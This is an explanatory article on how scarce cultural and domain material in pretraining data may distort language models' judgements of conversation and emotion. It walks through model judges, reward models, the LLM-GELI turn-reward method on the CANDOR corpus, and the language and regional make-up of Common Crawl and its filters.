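# Cultural and domain gaps in pretraining data, and how they limit language models' judgements of conversation and emotion

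## What does it mean for a language model to judge a conversation?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models can also assess text that others have written, including conversations. Given a transcript, a model can estimate how a listener felt, pick the more fitting of two replies, or score each turn (one speaker's contribution before the other speaks). Developers use these judgements to compare chatbots and to train them, so an older model's judgements of manners can affect how a new chatbot behaves.

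A model learns to give these verdicts largely from its training text. If that text contains little about how people in some culture turn down an invitation, or how a therapist talks differently from a friend, the model may judge such conversations poorly. A chatbot trained on those poor verdicts may then behave badly.

### What there is to judge

An affective judgement is about what someone feels. For example, when a woman's friend cancels dinner for the third time and she replies "Fine, no problem", a reader has to judge whether she is relaxed about it or hurt. A social judgement is about what is appropriate. When a guest declines more food, the host has to decide whether to clear the plates or offer again. A second offer is pestering in some homes, but in others the first refusal is only a courtesy, and a host who takes it literally looks stingy.

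These questions need different kinds of evidence. A researcher can ask the woman who wrote "Fine, no problem" whether she was hurt, and her answer carries some authority, although many studies have only outside observers' guesses. No single diner has the same authority on the second offer, because the answer depends on what the people around that table expect of one another. A group's shared expectation about how to act in a given situation is called a norm. Culture can influence feelings too. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024), a survey of research on culture in language technology, notes that perceptions of both politeness and emotion can vary across cultures.

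Their survey also offers a workable definition of culture as the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society share, and that arise and change as they interact. The field has not settled on a definition. Most studies, according to *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), leave culture undefined and measure a proxy that is easier to record. The usual proxies are language and nationality, and both are crude. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) cites linguists who hold that two people can share a language and differ in culture, or the reverse. *CulturePark* (2024), a project on cross-cultural dialogue, acknowledges that cultural boundaries are fluid and that religion, ethnicity and economic conditions cut across them. It still divides cultures by language, partly because the available tests are sorted that way.

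*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) argues that culture should be treated as a process that goes on between people, not as a stock of facts. A model could list every public holiday in Ethiopia and still be unable to describe how an Ethiopian host handles a refusal. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) raises a related problem with tests of culture, which may look cross-cultural while covering only a narrow part of it, such as national values measured by a questionnaire.

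People within one culture also disagree. Liu and colleagues mention tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north. Manners also vary by region, age, class and family. "Correct in this culture" can therefore mean at most that many members would accept the judgement, and a model that disagrees with one Korean rater is not necessarily wrong about Korean culture.

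A domain is a kind of conversation with its own purpose and rules, such as therapy or teaching. These rules can reverse ordinary courtesy. It is kind to give a friend the answer she is looking for, but a tutor who gives a pupil the answer straight away has probably failed at the job. Domains and cultures overlap, so a medical consultation follows both professional and local rules. A conversation takes place in an unfamiliar context when the model's training data contain little or nothing from its culture or domain.

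### Pretraining and the base model

Any grasp a language model has of hurt feelings or second helpings begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage of its development. The model works through a very large corpus, mostly text from the web, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

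A language model predicts the next line of a quarrel better if its parameters reflect how quarrels tend to go. It can therefore learn patterns of emotion and manners from predicting text, without anyone labelling which passages contain an insult or a condolence. It is less likely to learn a custom that rarely appears in the training data.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. The later stages, called post-training, turn a base model into an assistant that gives the name and stops.

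Model judges, reward models and chatbots all start from a base model. Lambert compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, because a team can improve the car enormously over a season, but only within the limits set by the chassis. He adds that the comparison fits light post-training better than the heavy post-training behind the most recent leading models. This matters for any claim about gaps in pretraining data, because post-training may fill those gaps and may also introduce errors unrelated to pretraining.

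### Three ways to get a verdict

The simplest way to get a judgement from a language model is to ask for one. A model judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare texts or conversations, with no special training for the task. An influential prompt that Lambert reproduces tells the model to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers, disregard their order and length, briefly explain its comparison, and then output A, B or a tie. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) sorts such judges by procedure. Some return a score or label directly, while others write out their reasoning first or rate several qualities separately, which for a conversation might be warmth and tact. But a prompt for a tact score seldom defines tact, so the standard has to come from the model's training.

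Another way is to train a model for the purpose. A reward is a number that tells a model in training how good an output was, and a reward model is a model trained to give such numbers in place of a human rater. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one score, and developers can build it on top of a pretrained language model, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The training material usually consists of comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the procedure adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the picks. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

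P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 50% of the time. A one-point lead for A raises this to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

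*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preferences. More exactly, it is a proxy for the preferences of the people who made the comparisons it was trained on, so its scores also reflect whatever those people took for granted about good manners.

The third way combines the other two. A prompted language model can take the human raters' place and produce the labels on which a reward model then trains, an arrangement known as AI feedback. Money is a large part of the reason. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label in 2026 at around a dollar or more, and of one from a strong model at under a cent. His rule of thumb for the trade-off is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while labels from models are low in noise and high in bias. A tired human rater errs in one direction on Monday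 and in the other on Tuesday, and over thousands of labels much of the error cancels. A model judge that misreads a custom is likely to misread it the same way every time, and collecting more of its labels will not help. (Human raters are only low in bias, one should add, if they know the custom themselves.)

Researchers mostly check a model's verdicts by comparing them with people's. *BriefMe* (2025), a set of tests for models that help lawyers write briefs, gave legal experts the same instructions as its model judge and compared the ratings. These comparisons use rater agreement, which is how closely independent raters' judgements match, usually corrected for chance. The correction can lower the score a lot. If two raters each call 90% of replies "fitting" but assign the labels at random, they would still be expected to agree on 82% of replies. If they actually agree on 85%, they have covered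 only 3 of the 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, gives them 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When human raters agree this little, it is hard to say what a model would have to match to be right.

### How rewards shape behaviour

The policy model is the model that learns from the rewards, typically a future chatbot. In the training loop that Lambert describes, the policy model receives a prompt and generates one or more answers, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy model's parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more probable and those in low-scoring answers less so. The loop runs over thousands or even millions of batches of prompts. Most versions also subtract a penalty as the policy model drifts away from its starting point:

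adjusted reward = reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which limits how far the model moves in any direction, good or bad.

Suppose the chatbot is the host in the dinner example, and the guest comes from a family where a host is expected to offer a second time. The reward model nevertheless gives 0.8 to the reply that clears the plates after the first refusal and 0.3 to the reply that offers again. The algorithm uses only these scores, with no input from the guest, so it makes clearing the plates more probable, just as it would if the scores were right. Because this adjustment changes parameters that the model also uses in other conversations, the model may start to accept a first refusal when someone declines a gift or a lift home, even though no one ever scored those exchanges.

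Long training can amplify the effect of a reward model's errors. Lambert describes a recurring pattern called over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Training pushes the policy model towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. An error that would rarely matter in a random sample of conversations can therefore affect many of the trained model's replies.

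Developers can also use a reward model without training another model on its scores. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot generates N answers and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (2025) stresses that this procedure leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged. The guest in the dinner table example would still lose the second helping under the faulty scores, but a better reward model would fix that immediately. After policy training, the mistake is in the chatbot's own parameters, so replacing the reward model no longer removes it.

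### A claim in four links

The worry about pretraining data and rewards comes from *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), which introduced a method called LLM-GELI for assigning rewards to single turns and named the problem among the method's limitations, without testing it. Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. Pretraining data contain little material from some cultures and domains.
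2. Because of that scarcity, language models judge feelings and manners worse in those cultures and domains.
3. The faulty judgements enter the rewards that developers use for training.
4. Training on those rewards spreads the faults into the behaviour of the policy model.

Each of these could be true while the next is false. A model might judge well in a thinly covered culture because its customs resemble those of a better-covered neighbour, or because the prompt explains them. It might also judge badly for reasons that more pretraining text would not fix, such as if the people who compared answers for the reward model all came from one country. We therefore can't infer poor judgement from a count of documents, or conclude from a low score on a test of manners that scarce data caused it. Testing whether scarce data is the cause requires varying the data while holding everything else fixed.

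A model's poor judgement also does no damage through rewards if developers never use its judgements, for example because human raters label the conversations instead. Even a wrong reward may be harmless. If a reward model scores every reply in Amharic one point too low, and the training method only compares replies to the same prompt, the error cancels out. Errors do damage when they put the replies in the wrong order.

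Even the order in which a reward model ranks answers is an imperfect guide to the results of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model with a perfect ranking of answers can be worse for training a policy model than a less accurate one, although a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N selection. Measuring a reward model's mistakes about a culture therefore can't replace testing the trained chatbot. The direct test would be to train one policy model on the faulty rewards and another on corrected ones, then have people from that culture compare how the two behave.

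## How does a model turn one rating into a reward for every turn?

Most people can say whether they enjoyed a half-hour conversation, but few would agree to go back over the recording and rate each thing the other person said. So a developer who wants to train a chatbot on such conversations tends to have only a session score, a single rating that a participant gives the whole conversation after it ends. Training requires more detailed feedback, because it has to make some replies more probable and others less so.

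Reward decomposition splits a session score into a reward for each turn. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* introduced LLM-GELI, a method in which a language model does the splitting. The model guesses what pleased or annoyed the listener, and those guesses become the rewards used to train the next model, without a person checking them.

### From a session score to a trained chatbot

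The conversations come from CANDOR, a public collection of 1,656 video calls between strangers. An average call lasts 31 minutes and has 159 turns. In a survey after each call, participants rated how positive or negative their feelings had been during the conversation. This rating, on a scale that runs to 100, serves as the session score.

Take a call between two people, A and B. B's answer becomes the score for A, on the reasoning that B was reacting to A's turns. LLM-GELI puts this score and the full transcript into a prompt for o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI. The prompt asks o3-mini to pick out the turns of A's that mattered and to give each a positive, negative or zero value. The values must add up to the session score:

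r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = R

Here R is the session score, T is the number of A's turns, and r₁ is the reward for A's first turn. The constraint is soft because it is only an instruction in the prompt, and o3-mini may still get the sum wrong.

This works only for a finished conversation that somebody has rated, and a chatbot in training keeps producing new replies that nobody has rated. The researchers therefore train a small reward model to imitate o3-mini's values. They build it on BART, an older language model with 406 million parameters, and give it only a turn and the text before it. Training minimises the squared error:

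loss = average of (r_t − r̂_t)²

In this formula, r_t is o3-mini's value for a turn and r̂_t is the reward model's prediction. B's one rating is the only human judgement that goes into the rewards, whereas a reward model that learns from comparisons needs raters to pick the better of two replies.

In the last step, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The policy model is Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers chose it because the training data of later Llama models may include CANDOR, which became public in March 2023. The training data of o3-mini may also include CANDOR, in which case o3-mini was splitting the scores of conversations it had already been trained on.

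### Who the speakers were

CANDOR's 1,456 participants were all based in the United States and talked between January and November 2020, according to *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, which uses the same corpus. *Pink noise in dyads’ semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment* reports that they signed up through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and were told to talk as if they had just met at a social event. They spoke English, but *The Relationship Between Surprisal and Prosodic Prominence in Conversation Reflects Intelligibility‐Oriented Pressures* notes that the corpus does not specify whether it was their first language.

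About 63% of the participants were white, 14% Asian, 8% Black and 7% Hispanic. About 61% had at least a bachelor's degree, and a similar share were under 35. Manners vary among Americans, and researchers could in principle use the corpus to test whether o3-mini judges some groups' conversations better than others'. The LLM-GELI experiments do not break down their results by demographic group.

Most participants also enjoyed their conversations. About 77% of the session scores are 70 or higher, and only about 2% are below 50. The corpus therefore contains few conversations that went badly and little evidence about what offends people. Friendly small talk between American strangers is also probably familiar to language models, so CANDOR tests the method under favourable conditions.

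### One sum, eighty unknowns

An average call has 159 turns, and about 80 of them are A's. The session score fixes only the sum of those 80 rewards, so 79 of them could take any value as long as the last one made the sum correct. Moving five points from one turn to another would also fit the rating equally well.

Suppose two new colleagues, A and B, talk over lunch, and B afterwards rates the conversation at 70. A takes five turns. After the third, B says nothing for eight seconds, and the transcript records the pause.

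| A's turn (invented) | Silence read as displeasure | Silence read as respect |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how B's week has gone | 15 | 10 |
| Recommends a café near the office | 20 | 10 |
| Mentions that her father died in the spring; B is silent, then says "I see" | −15 | 30 |
| Asks about B's children | 25 | 10 |
| Thanks B for the talk | 25 | 10 |
| **Sum** | **70** | **70** |

In the first split, A has embarrassed B by sharing something too private for a first lunch. In the second, B has paused out of respect for what A shared, and A's openness was the best part of the meal. Both splits satisfy the constraint, and the words "I see" fit either one. B could easily say which is right, but the method has no step for asking them.

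The judgement depends instead on o3-mini's expectation of what a silence means after such news, between people like these, which it can only have acquired in training. This is why LLM-GELI relies so heavily on the model's prior knowledge. That knowledge matters most for turns that get an ambiguous response. If B answers "Oh that's amazing, I love that", hardly any knowledge of local manners is needed to see that the turn was well received.

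Another way to choose among the splits is to pool many conversations and fit a single reward model whose turn rewards add up to the session score for each call. If disclosures followed by silence often appeared in highly rated calls, the fit would tend to raise their reward, whatever anyone believed about silence. LLM-GELI doesn't use this evidence when it assigns the values, because o3-mini splits each conversation separately.

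Pooling has not worked very well, though. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, tried several such methods on CANDOR. The most accurate was randomized return decomposition, which saves computation by estimating each conversation's sum from a random sample of its turns. It gave nearly every turn the same reward. Such uniform rewards reliably get the sums roughly right when most scores are high, but they give almost no information about which turns were good.

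Their own method, GELI, was the forerunner of LLM-GELI and added a hand-designed cue. Software classified B's facial expression after each of A's turns, and the turn got a target of 1 if the expression was positive and 0 if it was not. GELI then trained the reward model on both kinds of evidence together:

loss = λ × (error in the session sums) + (1 − λ) × (error in the facial targets)

The constant λ sets how much each part counts. The facial rule is crude, since people also smile out of politeness or embarrassment. But it is written down, so a reader who knows a culture where it fails can object to it. LLM-GELI replaces the rule with o3-mini's reading of the conversation. That is surely more flexible, and LLM-GELI presents the reduced need for hand design as a main advantage. But nobody can inspect the assumptions about manners that o3-mini applies.

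### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* warns that the pretraining data "may omit domain-specific conversational dynamics or culturally situated behaviors", and that the rewards may therefore be "inconsistent or misaligned in unfamiliar contexts". Inconsistency and misalignment are different problems, and the squared-error loss treats them very differently.

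Start with inconsistency. Suppose two of A's turns are practically identical, and o3-mini gives one of them +3 and the other −3. The reward model has to predict a single number x for both, so it minimises

(3 − x)² + (−3 − x)² = 18 + 2x²

The minimum is at x = 0. In general, squared error draws the prediction towards the average of the values for similar turns. If o3-mini labels silences as displeasure half the time and as respect the other half, the reward model learns to give such turns a reward of zero. A turn that should have scored +3 then ranks below a bland remark worth +1, although the reward model has not learnt that the turn is bad.

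Suppose o3-mini scores every such silence as displeasure. All the values are −3, the reward model predicts −3, and PPO trains the chatbot to avoid turns that listeners appreciated. If o3-mini instead gives −3 in three cases out of four and +3 in the fourth, the average is −1.5, which still has the wrong sign.

This problem does not show up in the training loss. The reward model misses every value by 3 in the inconsistent case, for a squared error of 9 per turn, but has zero error in the consistently wrong case. A developer who looked only at the loss would therefore prefer the second reward model.

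To check consistency, the researchers had a language model divide each conversation's rating among its turns twice for 10 conversations, with the randomness of its output left on. They then classed each turn as positive, as zero or negative, or as having no value. The two runs agreed on 89.1% of turns, a figure not corrected for chance. The larger problem is that the check can detect only random errors, which average out. If the model misread every silence in the same way, the two runs would still agree.

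The authors also report that small changes in the prompt's wording or formatting can alter the rewards significantly. They give no figures, and the consistency check used the same prompt both times. In practice, this sensitivity would create a systematic bias, which is worse than random inconsistency, because a developer normally uses one prompt for every conversation and any slant from its wording would not cancel out.

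### What the listener's face and voice add

More evidence about B would narrow down the ways to split the rating across turns. A second version of the method, Multimodal-LLM-GELI, gives o3-mini a description of B's reactions alongside the transcript. Software measures the pitch and loudness of B's voice, detects whether B is looking at the screen, nodding or smiling, and scores eight facial expressions, such as happiness, contempt and surprise. It averages each measure over each turn and describes the result in words. The small reward model still gets only text, so it has to learn which kinds of wording tend to please from the values o3-mini assigns using this extra information.

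In one exchange in the paper, A asks B, "are you done with school? have you finished college?" The question gets a neutral or slightly positive reward from the transcript alone, presumably because it shows interest, but a clearly negative one when the cues are added. The authors suggest that B's face or voice may have shown discomfort. That is plausible, since the question could easily embarrass someone who had dropped out, but they had no statement from B to check this against.

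Cues like these would also be of some help with the silent lunch. A nod during the pause would suggest that the silence was respectful, although none of the measures in the multimodal version records how long a pause lasts. But o3-mini would still have to interpret the cues, and it could misread them, since a smile at a painful moment can mean warmth in one setting and acute embarrassment in another. The paper adds that the software may extract a cue wrongly or oversimplify it when turning it into words.

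### How good were the turn rewards?

The LLM-GELI experiments measure the reward models in two ways. The first is the global loss, which is the squared difference between a conversation's real session score and the sum of its predicted turn rewards, averaged over conversations. The text-only version scores 25.0 and the multimodal version 24.3. Randomized return decomposition, the best earlier method on this measure, scores 172.2, and guessing the average session score every time scores 245.5. The square roots of these losses give typical errors, on the 100-point scale, of about 5 points for both LLM-GELI versions, 13 for randomized return decomposition and 16 for guessing the average.

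This is a large improvement, although the comparison may not be quite fair. The figures for the earlier methods are identical to those Lee and colleagues published the year before. They trained on 500 conversations and tested on 50, whereas the LLM-GELI reward models were trained on 360 and tested on 40. If the newer paper reused the older figures, the methods were tested on different conversations.

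The global loss can't show whether the turn rewards are right, because it depends only on their sum, and both splits in the invented lunch have the correct sum. A reward model could have zero global loss while scoring every good silence as bad and every bad one as good.

The second measure, which uses single turns, is the average reward for A's turns where B's face showed a happy expression, minus the average for A's other turns. If the rewards track B's reactions, the difference should be positive.

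| Source of the turn scores | Gap between happy and other expressions |
|---|---|
| LLM-GELI, text only | −0.001 |
| LLM-GELI, multimodal | 0.012 |
| Randomized return decomposition | 0.007 to 0.008 |
| GELI | 0.063 |
| Human readers | 0.087 ± 0.05 |

The text-only version shows no gap. Its turn rewards add up to the right total but have no visible relation to whether B looked pleased. The multimodal version has a small gap, which the authors call non-trivial, but it barely exceeds that of the pooling method, which had no access to faces. GELI's gap is larger partly because it was trained on the same facial signal that the measure uses.

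For the human figure, Lee and colleagues showed raters only the written dialogue and A's next turn, and asked whether that turn would leave the listener with a positive feeling. Ratings were slightly higher for turns to which B had responded with a happy face. The text therefore contained some information about B's reaction, which the text-only reward model apparently missed. The sizes of the human and model gaps are harder to compare, because the raters chose between two answers, while the rewards in an average call have to add up to a session score of perhaps 80. The model figures also have no error ranges, so a difference of 0.004 is impossible to interpret.

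### What people thought of the trained chatbots

A reward model with doubtful turn rewards might still train a better chatbot, so human ratings of the trained chatbot matter. The researchers recruited 300 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker read part of a conversation and a set of anonymous next replies, then ticked all the replies that met a given description. The results cover nine descriptions, three of which appear below. The numbers are the percentage of samples in which the chatbot's reply got a tick, with the spread across three subsets of the samples.

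| Test conversations and criterion | Llama 2 before training | LLM-GELI, text only | LLM-GELI, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANDOR: likely to give positive feelings | 22.0 ± 3.3 | 25.3 ± 3.8 | 23.3 ± 1.3 |
| CANDOR: would talk to it again | 16.3 ± 4.7 | 20.0 ± 1.4 | 21.3 ± 0.5 |
| CANDOR: makes sense | 94.3 ± 2.5 | 93.7 ± 0.9 | 94.7 ± 2.5 |
| SODA: likely to give positive feelings | 3.3 ± 2.6 | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 5.7 ± 0.9 |
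| SODA: would talk to it again | 5.3 ± 1.7 | 3.7 ± 2.6 | 6.3 ± 0.5 |
| SODA: makes sense | 99.3 ± 0.5 | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.3 ± 0.5 |
| ESConv: likely to give positive feelings | 17.0 ± 3.6 | 35.0 ± 5.3 | 36.0 ± 2.9 |
| ESConv: would talk to it again | 17.1 ± 5.8 | 31.1 ± 9.6 | 39.9 ± 5.0 |
| ESConv: makes sense | 92.0 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 3.7 | 77.0 ± 3.5 |

On CANDOR, the gains are mostly small. The clearest is in how interesting the replies were, which rose from 8.7% before training to 18.0% for the text-only version and 21.7% for the multimodal one. Positive feelings improved less, even though the session score measures them and training would be expected to help them most. The text-only version gained about three points on that criterion and the multimodal version about one. The paper marks only the text-only gain as statistically significant, although the ranges overlap.

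SODA is a collection of social dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. On these dialogues, the text-only version did not clearly beat Llama 2 on any of the nine criteria and scored lower on five. The multimodal version did better on six, by one to two points each. Combining the two results would hide the text-only version's weaker scores, which matter because that version relies on the model's reading of the words alone.

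ESConv consists of real conversations in which one person gives another emotional support. Training made the replies much warmer, but the share that made sense fell from 92% to 83% for the text-only version and 77% for the multimodal one. The share that responded specifically to what the user had written also fell, from 89% to about 75% for both versions. The authors take the results as evidence that the method carries over to settings like therapy. That seems too generous, because someone in distress may well be worse off with a warm reply that doesn't fit what they wrote.

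All these figures come from a single training run per method. The spreads reflect differences between subsets of the test samples, and repeating the training might have changed the results by more than that. The percentages also depend heavily on the set-up. When Lee and colleagues ran a similar evaluation on SODA in 2024, 70% of replies from Llama 2 without further training met the criterion for positive feelings, compared with 3.3% in the later evaluation. On CANDOR, GELI's lead over Llama 2 on this criterion was about 18 points in the 2024 evaluation and under 4 in the later one.

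Without knowing it, the crowd workers who rated the CANDOR samples also saw what the real person had said next. They gave that reply the tick for positive feelings in only 7.7% of samples, about a third of the rate for untrained Llama 2. Many of the real replies are brief, such as "All right" or "Mhm. Yeah." Yet the people on those calls mostly rated the conversations highly. A crowd worker who reads one reply in isolation is evidently judging something other than what B experienced over half an hour, and a well-timed "yeah" may add more to a conversation than it appears to in a transcript.

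None of the experiments in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* varies culture, though separate tests of reward models do. The ESConv experiment changes the domain, but its crowd workers rated the trained chatbot's replies, and no one tested whether o3-mini can correctly split a support session's score across its turns. The researchers did not record where the crowd workers came from. They cite general figures for the platform, where about 75% of workers are in the United States and 16% in India.

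### Dropping the sum and checking the turns

The requirement that turn rewards add up to the session score is a design choice. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, tested what happens without it. Their conversations take place in Sotopia, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping trip. A model judge, GPT-4o from OpenAI, rates how far each character achieved its goal. GPT-4o then reads the whole conversation again and gives each turn a credit between 0 and 1 for its contribution. The reward is the product of the two:

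reward for a turn = session score × credit for that turn

Two turns can both get full credit, because the rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total. Yu and colleagues compared this with a version that rescales the credits so that the rewards add up to the session score. A chatbot trained without rescaling reached an average goal score of 7.21 out of 10 on the harder scenarios, against 6.74 with rescaling. The researchers attribute the difference to the labelling model's greater freedom. A fixed sum also gives the same helpful remark a smaller reward in a conversation full of helpful remarks than in one with few. The gain from dropping the fixed sum may not carry over to LLM-GELI, which allows negative values where the rescaled version did not. LLM-GELI's experiments also include no version without a fixed sum.

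Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4o credit each turn on three dimensions: progress towards the goal, effect on the relationship, and whether it brought out new information. Averaging the three raised the goal score to 7.81. For the silent lunch, separate dimensions would at least require GPT-4o to judge what the disclosure did for the relationship, though it would still rely on the same prior knowledge of silences.

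One comparison supports the idea that a judge needs to see the listener's reaction. When GPT-4o could read only the conversation up to the turn in question, the trained chatbot scored 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 it scored before reward training. When GPT-4o could read the whole conversation, the chatbot scored 7.81. What B says next is evidence about A's turn, and without it a labelling model has to rely mostly on its general expectations.

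The three methods differ most in what their developers checked against people. Lee and colleagues tested GELI's assumption that a listener's face carries information about how a turn was received, and then had people rate the chatbot. For LLM-GELI, the only check was people's ratings of the chatbot. Yu and colleagues checked the turn rewards directly. Four annotators scored every turn in 20 conversations, and the researchers correlated their scores with GPT-4o's. These correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.72 to 0.93 between the annotators. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the annotators somewhat less than they agreed with one another.

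Yu and colleagues also report that labels from different language models correlate above 0.7, which shows, as they argue, that the labelling does not depend on GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because models that learnt from similar web text could share a misreading. Human ratings are a reason for some caution. Adding the relationship and information dimensions improved the trained chatbot by 0.60 points on GPT-4o's scores, but by 0.09 on the scores of human annotators, who rated 28 conversations per method.

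The check on turn rewards is still the most direct of the three, and researchers could run a similar one in any culture with annotators who know the local manners. But it covers only 20 conversations, and language models played both characters in them. The annotators could judge whether GPT-4o's credits looked sensible, but there was no human listener whose feelings could be compared with the credits.

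## Which conversations and customs are scarce in pretraining data?

o3-mini interprets silence in a conversation using patterns from its training text, which OpenAI has not published. Nobody outside the company can check how many Korean business lunches or Nigerian condolence visits that text describes. Researchers instead study open corpora, which consist mostly of web pages, as the leading laboratories' own corpora probably do.

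A conversation or custom may be scarce in pretraining data because few web pages come from its language or region, or because filters remove those pages before training. Or nobody may have written the conversation down, or the people who follow the custom may find it too obvious to mention. Researchers have studied page counts and filters in some detail, but unwritten conversations and unstated customs are harder to measure because they leave little text to count.

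### Few pages from some languages and regions

The non-profit Common Crawl regularly downloads billions of web pages and lets anyone use them. It lists Google, Meta and Hugging Face among the organisations that have built pretraining corpora from its archive. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl. Turkish accounted for 1.35%, Persian for 0.70% and Arabic for 0.65%. Arabic has several times as many speakers as Turkish but about half as many pages.

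Common Crawl acknowledges that its crawl over-represents English. Estimates of English's share of the web vary widely with the method. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that only about 20% of web pages are in English, 19% in Chinese and nearly 4% in Hindi. W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages, puts English at nearly 50%. Since late 2024, Common Crawl has asked speakers of other languages to suggest sites. Vaughan, an engineer there, reports that 67 people have helped add more than 4,700 addresses. This is still a small start, though each address can lead the crawler to many more pages.

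Web addresses also give a rough idea of where pages come from, because endings such as .ke and .fr belong to countries. Common Crawl publishes the shares by continent:

| Ending of the web address | 2015 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 4.69% | 28.61% | 29.70% |
| Asia | 0.81% | 7.16% | 8.89% |
| South America | 0.51% | 2.18% | 2.97% |
| North America | 0.84% | 1.36% | 1.59% |
| Oceania | 0.85% | 1.66% | 1.48% |
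| Africa | 0.17% | 0.48% | 0.61% |
| .com and .net, no continent | 76.47% | 48.68% | 44.95% |

Africa's share has more than tripled since 2015 but is still well under 1%, although the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people. The true shares for Africa and North America are probably higher, since many African sites and most American ones use .com.

Developers then turn the crawl into a corpus. Two of the largest open ones are FineWeb, which holds over 15 trillion tokens of English, and FineWeb-2, which holds about 3 trillion words in all other languages together. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model with openly documented training data, used FineWeb-2, and *Apertus* (2025) breaks that corpus down by language. Eight European languages, Mandarin and Japanese account for about three-quarters of the documents. Italian has nearly four times as many documents as Arabic.

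Language is still only a rough proxy for culture, so Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to assign each of the 30.9 billion documents in the two corpora to a country. They used only the web address and related records, and could place about a quarter of the documents. They also sorted topics from the pages into 14 cultural categories, such as values, knowledge and communicative goals. Every category had at least 50 documents in each of 19 world regions, but that is a low threshold, and the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100.

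Counting documents by category, language and country reveals gaps at a finer scale. English from the United Kingdom has 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa from Malawi has 546, with fewer than 50 in any category. Nearly 10% of these combinations have fewer than 50 documents. That figure excludes places with fewer than 500 usable documents, which the researchers did not sort into categories. The category labels are unreliable (two people sorting the same topics reached a kappa of only 0.25), so the document counts are more trustworthy than any claim about a particular category.

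A gap can also come from how researchers sample the data. An earlier version of this audit used about one-fiftieth of the English pages and found almost nothing from the Caribbean. The gap disappeared in the full data because much of the region's writing is in English.

Even when a language has many pages in a dataset, they may come from very few websites. In about a third of the language and country pairs that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined, more than half of the documents came from one website. In 83 pairs, all of them did, and the site was typically a multilingual portal or a "content farm" of machine-translated pages. If an advice column is machine-translated into Khmer, its advice on how to treat a mother-in-law still reflects the customs of the place where the original author lived.

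News is another common substitute for everyday writing. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of Turkmen, 6.8% of Khmer and 6.5% of Amharic. These outlets range from government mouthpieces to independent public broadcasters, which supply a similar share of Māori and Scottish Gaelic pages. A state news agency's report on a wedding may name the minister who attended, but it is unlikely to describe how the hosts pressed food on the guests. Some languages have little news either. In the collection of Common Crawl news articles that *Infini-News* (2026) describes, coverage of five languages is four to six orders of magnitude below that of the largest ones, and in some months the crawler found no publisher for some of them.

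### What filters remove

Raw web crawls contain a lot of spam, menus and error messages, so developers filter them before training. The filters' rules for what counts as good text suit some writers better than others.

A web page can only enter a Somali corpus if software recognises it as Somali. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, tested eight language detectors, partly on web text that native speakers had labelled in 109 languages. None worked well on every type of text. For most poorly covered languages, the only text available for training a detector is religious, often a Bible translation. A detector trained this way will probably recognise a sermon more readily than a chat between teenagers making plans. GlotLID, a widely used detector, does favour religious text when it sorts web pages. Language detectors can therefore remove casual conversation from the data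 for a language that already has little of it.

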